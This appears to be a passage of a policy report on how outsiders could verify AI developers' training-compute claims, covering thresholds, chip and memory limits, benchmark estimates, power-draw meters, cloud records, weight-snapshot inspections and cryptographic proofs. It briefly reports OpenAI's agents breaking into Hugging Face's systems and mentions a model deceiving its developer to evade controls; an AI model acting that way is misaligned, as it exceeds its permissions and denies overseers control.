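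McCandlish's case for the lower figure is that better algorithms, not just more compute, produced much of the recent progress. He expects that capabilities could improve faster as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He still considers compute important, but wants regulators to look at capabilities and the pace of automated research too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a similar comment from an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Writing in a personal capacity, the employee said that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

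McCandlish's other example is weaker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside regulation. That is true only if the OpenAI models involved used less than 10^26 FLOP, but he also said that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures. Even if the models were above the threshold, SB 53 might not have required a report, because it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Its definition of a reportable incident also covers other cases, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, so whether the break-in was reportable depends on details of the incident as well as on compute.

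David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he called it about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. He thinks it would impose costs on smaller developers that large laboratories could absorb more easily. In a September post, he suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might be seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), a conservative commentary that agrees with him, quotes the post at length.

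His objection would be strong against a threshold based on compute alone. Heim and Koessler estimate that the hardware for 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, and at that price many start-ups could reach such a threshold. Anthropic's proposal exempts them unless they also meet the revenue or spending test. The objection still has some force for a company that earns more than $500 million from AI but doesn't build the most capable models.

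Sacks's other point depends on how much compute leading models use. If they use 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 is a hundred times too low to single them out. If McCandlish is right, some leading models used less than ten times that threshold, which puts them below the one in SB 53. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since Sacks was describing leading models in general and McCandlish only Claude, but neither comes with the inputs needed to check it.

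### Enough chips for one large run or many small ones

At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do that in 29 days, compared with 20 days at 60 per cent utilisation and 59 days at 20 per cent. Over a full year at 40 per cent, the same cluster could complete twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP or one run of 1.2 × 10^27. An outsider who knows only that a developer has the cluster can't tell which of these it did.

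Anthropic's claim sets an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP on the compute used by most of its 2026 models. A checker would have to show that most of those models exceeded the limit to refute the claim, but a chip count shows only how much compute a developer could have used. The count could confirm the claim if Anthropic had too few chips to reach 10^26 FLOP. For a 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation, that would mean fewer than about 32,500 H100s.

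Anthropic almost certainly has enough computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. One per cent of this could perform 10^26 FLOP in 15 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* places Anthropic well behind OpenAI in 2025, but among the five leading laboratories by compute. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, so a list of the chips it owns would understate its computing power.

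As with DeepSeek, a company can have many chips and still do small training runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs. If Anthropic divides its compute similarly, outsiders who infer the size of a training run from the size of a data centre will overestimate the run, as McCandlish says they do.

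An older cost figure gives the claim some support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. If this means $20 million to $50 million, at $2 to $4 per H100-hour and 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, the training compute would be between 5 × 10^24 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26. But this figure also comes from Anthropic, and Amodei said in the same post that spending on training was still rising, so later models may have used much more.

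### A memory ceiling of 500 trillion parameters

Memory gives no tighter limit on training compute here than the chip count does. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 80 GB each has 8 million GB of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, it could hold the model states for 500 trillion parameters, about 300 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has. Training a dense model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take 3 × 10^31 FLOP, or about 24,000 years on the same cluster.

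A model near the disputed thresholds needs little memory, as the table shows. The table assumes dense models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, 80 GB H100s and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Minimum chips for memory | Days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 58 | 3 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 183 | 29 |
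| 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 578 | 293 |

A model trained with 10^27 FLOP would exceed Anthropic's stated limit tenfold, but its model states would fill less than 1 per cent of the cluster's memory.

*Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a tighter limit. It argues that the practical size of a model, particularly a reasoning model, depends on the memory of one server, rack or pod, because chips within such a unit can exchange data especially quickly. It puts that memory at 0.64 to 1.44 TB for an eight-chip Nvidia server, 6 TB for a rack of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips and 49 TB for a pod of 256 Google TPUs, which it suggests Anthropic might use in 2026.

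A 49 TB pod could hold the model states of about 3 trillion parameters under the standard recipe. This figure is a more realistic guide to model size than 500 trillion, but it is not a maximum, because developers can spread a model over several units, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B. Even with an exact parameter count, the number of training tokens would still be unknown.

### Estimating compute from test scores

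Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders can't count its parameters as they can for Llama or DeepSeek-V3. When a developer publishes too little information to use either compute formula, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.

Epoch AI starts with models whose training compute and benchmark scores are both known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute, then uses the curve to find the amount of compute that would normally produce the closed model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate more reliable, and Epoch AI tests the method by leaving out some of the results. It can also adjust the estimate for what it knows about the developer's hardware.

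Epoch AI's database has two ratings with wider margins than "Confident". The table applies each rating's 90 per cent range to the 10^26 threshold.

| Rating | Margin | Whole range is below 10^26 if the estimate is under | Whole range is above 10^26 if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

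Epoch AI usually gives its lowest rating to estimates built almost entirely on plausible guesses about hardware and training time. Its example is GPT-4, for which it relied on second-hand reports. If an estimate for a Claude model had the same rating, even a central value of 10^27 FLOP would be compatible with Anthropic's claim.

A more basic problem with using benchmarks to test this claim is that the method assumes the closed model turns compute into capability about as efficiently as the reference models. Epoch AI tries to choose reference models with similar efficiency, but McCandlish says that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. Suppose the reference models need 3 × 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain score. The curve would give the same figure for a Claude model with that score, but if Anthropic's methods were four times as efficient, the true figure would be 7.5 × 10^25.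 Amodei has estimated that the cost of training to a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year, so reference models only a year old could cause an error of this size.

Kaplan's data illustrate that capability scores alone can be a poor guide to training compute. He compared models' pre-training loss, their error at predicting text after the main training stage, with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, which can raise capability considerably without changing pre-training loss. A checker using only the scores would assign o3 more compute than GPT-4.5,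 although the loss figures suggest that GPT-4.5 had the larger pre-training run.

Among 2026 models, DeepSeek's two open-weight V4 models have 6PD estimates, both below 10^25 FLOP. For closed models, the only figures from the dispute are two round numbers, Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP and Sacks's 10^27, and the reports don't link either to a named model.

### Disclosures that would make the claim checkable

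McCandlish acknowledged that laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons and that publishing Anthropic's figures has a downside. A few more details about each model would still make a large difference.

| Disclosure | What a checker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Names of the models below and above 10^26 FLOP | Establish what "most" means |
| Active parameters and training tokens | Calculate 6PD |
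| Chip type, number format and chip-hours for each stage | Calculate a maximum, and the implied utilisation |
| Tokens generated and used in reinforcement learning | Add work that a pre-training estimate leaves out |
| Treatment of earlier base models and synthetic data | Compare the total with legal definitions |

Chip-hours alone could be enough to check the smaller models. An H100 running constantly at its 16-bit peak would need 28 million hours to execute 10^26 FLOP, or 14 million at its 8-bit peak. If Anthropic showed that all stages of a model's training took fewer hours in total than the figure for the precision used, the model must have used less than 10^26 FLOP, whatever its architecture or utilisation. At a normal utilisation of 40 per cent, this test would work for 16-bit runs of up to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Checking larger runs would also require the actual utilisation or the token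 count.

Reinforcement learning could determine whether a model close to the threshold counts as under 10^26 FLOP. Suppose pre-training took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then generated and trained on half as many tokens during reinforcement learning. At 8P operations per token (2P to generate it and 6P to train on it), reinforcement learning would add 4 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 10^26. A developer that counted only pre-training would report 40 per cent less. The total also depends on how the developer counts a base model shared by several releases. Epoch AI includes the base model's pre-training in each model's total, but a developer that counted only the additional training could report a much smaller number.

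Anthropic's proposed rules would not by themselves make these figures public. The framework's lists of what developers must publish don't include training compute, and it would forbid independent evaluators to disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. California may require more disclosure. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That figure would help test McCandlish's argument about automated research, but it would not give the training compute of any particular Claude model. An evaluator with access to the training records could check Anthropic's statement without revealing trade secrets by publishing only whether each model was above or below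 the threshold.

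## Chip-hours from meters, cloud providers and auditors

An outsider could test a claim like Anthropic's with a record of chip-hours that Anthropic did not write. The memory minimum can't replace that record, because it doesn't depend on how long a run lasted or on utilisation. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices among the things a verifier can measure. These measurements show what a cluster can do, so a verifier would need readings taken during the run to find out what it did. The readings could come from a power meter, the company that rents out the chips, the chips themselves, or an auditor with access to the developer's logs.

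### Estimating FLOP from power draw

Every operation uses energy, so a cluster's electricity consumption roughly indicates how much computation it has done. One researcher has tested how accurate this indication is in two small experiments. The first used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board Nvidia computer that draws at most 25 watts. The researcher trained small transformers of various shapes on random tokens and recorded the board's power draw and how often its memory controller was busy. To get the true totals, the researcher used software that counts operations from the dimensions of each multiplication.

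The estimator takes the energy used, subtracts what went on anything other than arithmetic, and divides the rest by the energy per operation:

FLOP ≈ (E − mB − Kt) / e

E is the energy used above the idle level, B the number of bytes moved to and from memory, and t the duration. The energy per byte is m, the constant overhead in watts is K, and the energy per operation is e. No data sheet lists these three values, so the researcher fitted them to 14 training runs with known totals and tested the formula on seven others. The researcher repeated this with 200 random divisions of the same 21 runs. The average error was 4.5 per cent, with almost no bias in either direction, but in 59 per cent of the divisions at least one of the seven estimates was wrong by more than 10 per cent.

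The second experiment used two V100s, an older data-centre chip, connected by a fast link. The researcher added the traffic on that link as a third reading and measured each of 88 configurations ten times.

| Hardware and method | Readings | Error on runs not used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, formula | Power, memory activity | 4.5% (mean) |
| Two V100s, formula | Power, memory activity, link traffic | 15.1% (median) |
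| Two V100s, formula | Power only | 12.9% (median) |
| Two V100s, small neural network | Power, memory activity, link traffic | 10.4% (median) |

The formula that met the researcher's 10 per cent error target on the Jetson missed it on the V100s, and the additional readings made the formula less accurate. Replacing it with a small neural network brought the error close to the target. Both methods have to be fitted again for each type of hardware, so somebody has to run known workloads on that hardware first.

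An error of 10 per cent would still be much better than the factor of 1.3 to 1.7 that comes from guessing utilisation, and well within the EU's 30 per cent margin. It is unclear whether the error would stay that low for a real run. Each V100 held a complete copy of its model, so the experiment did not test models split across chips, as all large models are. The first experiment used only 32-bit numbers and the second only 16-bit ones, so neither shows what happens when the checker doesn't know the format. The developer also has to cooperate. When the researcher designed training runs to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and the worst estimate was 41 per cent too low.

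Kimpson, Baker and Graham conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power measurements alone put only a loose limit on how much compute could have been used, though the limit is tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work. Power draw also reflects any recomputation, which developers correctly leave out of their declared compute.

### What a cloud company's records show

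Cloud companies already keep detailed records to bill by the hour and keep their machines working. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They conclude that providers could usually tell what kind of work a customer is doing, and how much, without looking at the customer's code or data. The table matches the kinds of record they describe to the terms in the two compute formulas.

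| Record | Do providers collect it? | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | N, L and H |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the chips worked on one task |
| Activity of each chip's processing units and memory | Some do | An estimate of U |
| Code, data and training settings | No | P and D |

Billing data are the hardest for a customer to alter. A customer who rents 2,048 H100s for 60 days is billed for 2.9 million chip-hours. At the 16-bit peak, those hours could yield 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 4.2 × 10^24, well below it. The bill alone therefore can't settle whether the customer crossed the threshold, but it does rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP on those machines.

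The size of an order is a clue to the type of work, since few customers need tens of thousands of connected chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the hardware formula gives only about 38,000 chips. A provider that looked only for orders of at least 60,000 would miss some customers who could reach 10^26 in 90 days.

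Network data help distinguish one large training run from many small ones. The network's layout shows which servers can exchange data and so could belong to the same run. During large-scale training, the chips are busy at a fairly constant rate, they exchange data in patterns that reflect how the developer has divided the model, and little traffic enters or leaves the cluster. A service that answers users' questions exchanges much more data with computers outside the cluster. Traffic across the cluster's boundary can also indicate that servers elsewhere are taking part in the run.

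Heim and colleagues cite classifiers trained to recognise these patterns in readings from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, which distinguished ten types of model with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that the researchers generated most of the jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware, and that real customers would vary more. An error rate of 5 per cent may also be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They therefore suggest asking customers with very large clusters to declare what they are running, checking the declarations against the readings, and investigating further where useful, especially when the classifier's result is uncertain.

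Even good records give only an upper bound on one model's compute, because the customer may have split the hours among several training runs, experiments and services, or left some chips idle. Counters inside the chips can replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one, but they record every operation, including recomputed ones and those unrelated to the model. A provider that can tell which hours belonged to which job can tighten the bound, but only for hours on its own machines. Anthropic has worked with both Amazon and Google and also rents capacity from SpaceX, so a complete account of one Claude model might need records from several companies.

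### When the provider is the developer

Developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, receive no bill from an independent company. Their internal records may be just as detailed, but the company whose declaration is being checked keeps them. BLOOM is the clearest exception among the documented runs, because BigScience trained it on a French public supercomputer, whose operator presumably has its own records.

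Close partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers can cause a similar problem. Heim and colleagues write that partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI, or Amazon and Anthropic, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both companies profit when the developer advances quickly. They recommend additional outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. In the longer term, they would consider licensing providers and requiring them to stay sufficiently independent of their customers.

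They also want the rules to cover companies that supply computing power only to themselves. The 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, partly did this by requiring the owners of very large clusters to report their location and capacity. Its threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B had a sixth of that capacity. Reporting capacity would have given the government N and H for each cluster, but not the hours any one model took to train.

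### Snapshots of the weights

The amount of memory that the model states occupy stays the same throughout a run, but their values change at every step. A copy of the values therefore contains evidence of how far training has progressed, which their size does not. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system of inspections that uses such copies:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The developer stores the copy. The chip computes a hash of it, a short code that in practice only this exact copy could produce, and saves the hash where the developer can't change it.
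2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and full checkpoints at regular intervals. It gives the inspector hashes of the transcript, so that it can't rewrite the transcript later.
3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of owners, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the saved hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that the weights came from.
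5. The inspector chooses a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and repeats the training steps in between with the recorded data. The result should be very close to the later checkpoint. It won't be identical, because small hardware-level differences add up.
6. If the transcript passes, the inspector can work out the run's training compute from it.

To protect trade secrets, steps 5 and 6 would take place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector would learn only whether the checks succeeded.

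Repeating short segments takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. A training step of DeepSeek-V3 took about 20 seconds on 2,048 chips, so 100 steps come to about 1,130 chip-hours, or 0.04 per cent of pre-training. A trusted cluster of 256 such chips could repeat them in four and a half hours at the same speed per chip. To meet the memory minimum without offloading, the cluster would need at least 110 to 118 chips.

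The number of inspections depends mainly on how much of the available chip time a run takes up. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and that the inspector wants a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip from any large run within 30 days of its end. From his formula, the number of chips to inspect each year is roughly:

Inspections per year ≈ 2.4 × (chip-hours available in a year) / (chip-hours of the run)

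The table gives Shavit's results for H100s. GPT-3 and PaLM are earlier models from OpenAI and Google. The two largest runs are projections.

| Run | Training compute | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
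| One trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures are cautious because they assume that the chips run at full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run takes two and a half times as many chip-hours, so 771 inspections would fall to about 310. But the 90 per cent chance applies only to runs of at least twice the compute listed, because a snapshot from before the threshold does not prove that the run crossed it; the developer could have stopped there. For that chance to apply to runs of 10^25 FLOP, the inspector would have to use a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and inspect twice as many chips.

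Shavit also considers a future world stock equal to 30 million H100s. Detecting training runs of about 10^25 FLOP would then take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Epoch AI recently estimated the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents, two thirds of Shavit's figure. By the same method, inspecting that stock would require about 155 inspectors.

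Staffing the inspections looks manageable, but the technical requirements are harder to meet. The chips need software that saves snapshots and hardware that prevents the owner from replacing that software. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features. The same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for a chip to detect when it was training a neural network. Until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt from inspection.

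Step 5 also has a gap. The method of repeating sampled segments comes from earlier research on proving who trained a model, and later papers showed that the original test could accept false transcripts. Shavit needs a stricter test because the developer in his scheme knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the run cost. He defines what such a test must achieve but leaves finding one to future research.

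### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it carried out a computation as described without revealing the data or the weights. Such a proof could in principle confirm a run's training compute with much less need to trust either side, but existing systems are far too slow. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reviews these systems before proposing its own. The largest model for which any of the existing systems can prove a result has about 13 billion parameters. For a model of that size, one system proves a single forward pass in just under 15 minutes. Another takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training had about 235,000 steps, on a model 50 times as large. An earlier estimate cited in the preprint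 puts the overhead of proving a full training run at about 500,000 times the training itself.

Another obstacle is that these systems use exact arithmetic, whereas AI chips round the result of nearly every operation. The developer has to first convert the model's numbers to a different format, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the developer prove only sampled steps of a training run. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and the model's design. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results from every layer at every step, while the auditor's device records hashes of the data passing between servers. The auditor can then pick a step at random. The developer repeats that step and proves that the promised design, data and weights produce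 results and traffic that match the hashes. As in Shavit's scheme, the auditor checks samples, but a cryptographic proof replaces the inspector's own re-run.

They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that comes from making the chips repeat a calculation bit for bit, which normal training software does not do. They put this part at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The estimate for a large run does not fully match how Llama 3.1 405B was trained. It assumes that the developer divides the model states among the chips as in ZeRO's third stage, but Meta also split the work inside each layer among the eight chips of a server. For that kind of splitting, the settings that make results repeatable currently reduce communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent, and the proposal relies on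 special software that has not yet been deployed.

The design covers only pre-training of dense models, which excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, both DeepSeek-V4 models and Kimi K2. One difficulty with these may be that the router decides during training which chips exchange data, so the traffic is harder to specify in advance. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and traffic between chips in the same server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the design could be extended to all of these without starting again. They list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years, which would mean 2029.

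That seems optimistic for a system whose main performance figures are targets. It would also arrive after several more generations of models, many of which may be mixtures of experts with long reinforcement-learning stages. For the next few years, regulators checking a training run will have to rely on records and people.

### A database of every chip-hour

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026), Lifland argues that AI companies should regularly report how they divide their total compute between research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors should check the reports. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants companies to slow it down. The disclosures are meant to make a promise to slow down credible, for example by showing that a company uses no more than a certain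 share of its compute to make models more capable.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which a company keeps a database of all the chip-hours it uses. Each entry lists the type of chip, the time window and who started the job. For research and training, it also includes the code, the datasets and links to any further jobs that resulted. For models answering questions, it includes the model's name and the number of tokens. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the entries into categories using a mixture of AI and human review. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with the conversion rates, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it classed as unrelated to capabilities. An independent auditor then verifies the disclosure.

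The shares in the table come from Dean and Larsen's example disclosure. The last column applies them to a company with 100,000 H100s.

| Use of compute | Share | Million chip-hours in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training that improves capabilities | 64% | 21.5 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 6.4 |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% | 0.7 |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 1.3 |
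| Other research | 4% | 1.3 |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 |

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version would withstand a company determined to mislead its auditors. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even against significant efforts to deceive. That figure is a projection for a scheme they are proposing, so it deserves less weight than an error rate from completed audits.

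The figure also shows how a company allocates its chip-hours, not how many FLOP it used to train a particular model. In the example, 21.5 million chip-hours went into capabilities. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which could be part of one large training run or hundreds of experiments. The capabilities category also doesn't match any legal definition of training compute. It includes failed experiments, which the European Commission leaves out of a model's total.

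An error of 6 per cent is small relative to a company's total compute but large relative to the compute used to train a single model. If it is a share of all the company's compute, the error for 100,000 H100s is 53 million chip-hours a year. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough for 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than seven times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An audit of that accuracy could confirm that a company had moved half its compute from research to customers, but not that a model had stayed below the threshold.

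The database behind the disclosure would be more useful for that purpose. An auditor could follow the links between jobs, add up the hours that went into one model and multiply them by the peak speed of each type of chip. This would give a maximum for the model's training compute, which the auditor could turn into an estimate using the company's logs of training speed. For a model well below a threshold, the maximum alone would be enough. The entries for research and training don't have to name the model, so the auditor would need to identify it from the code.

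Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosures where false statements have consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports. They expect legal liability to lead chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully themselves. But they acknowledge that executives might still lie, or that employees might mislead them.

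Lifland says auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using other chips elsewhere. Every source of chip-hours depends on the second check. A meter measures only the machines connected to it, a cloud company has records only for its own customers, and a cryptographic proof covers only the run that the developer submitted. Shavit proposes a register that follows each chip from the factory to its owner. He considers this feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Whoever kept the register would still have to find the chips that those plants had already sold.
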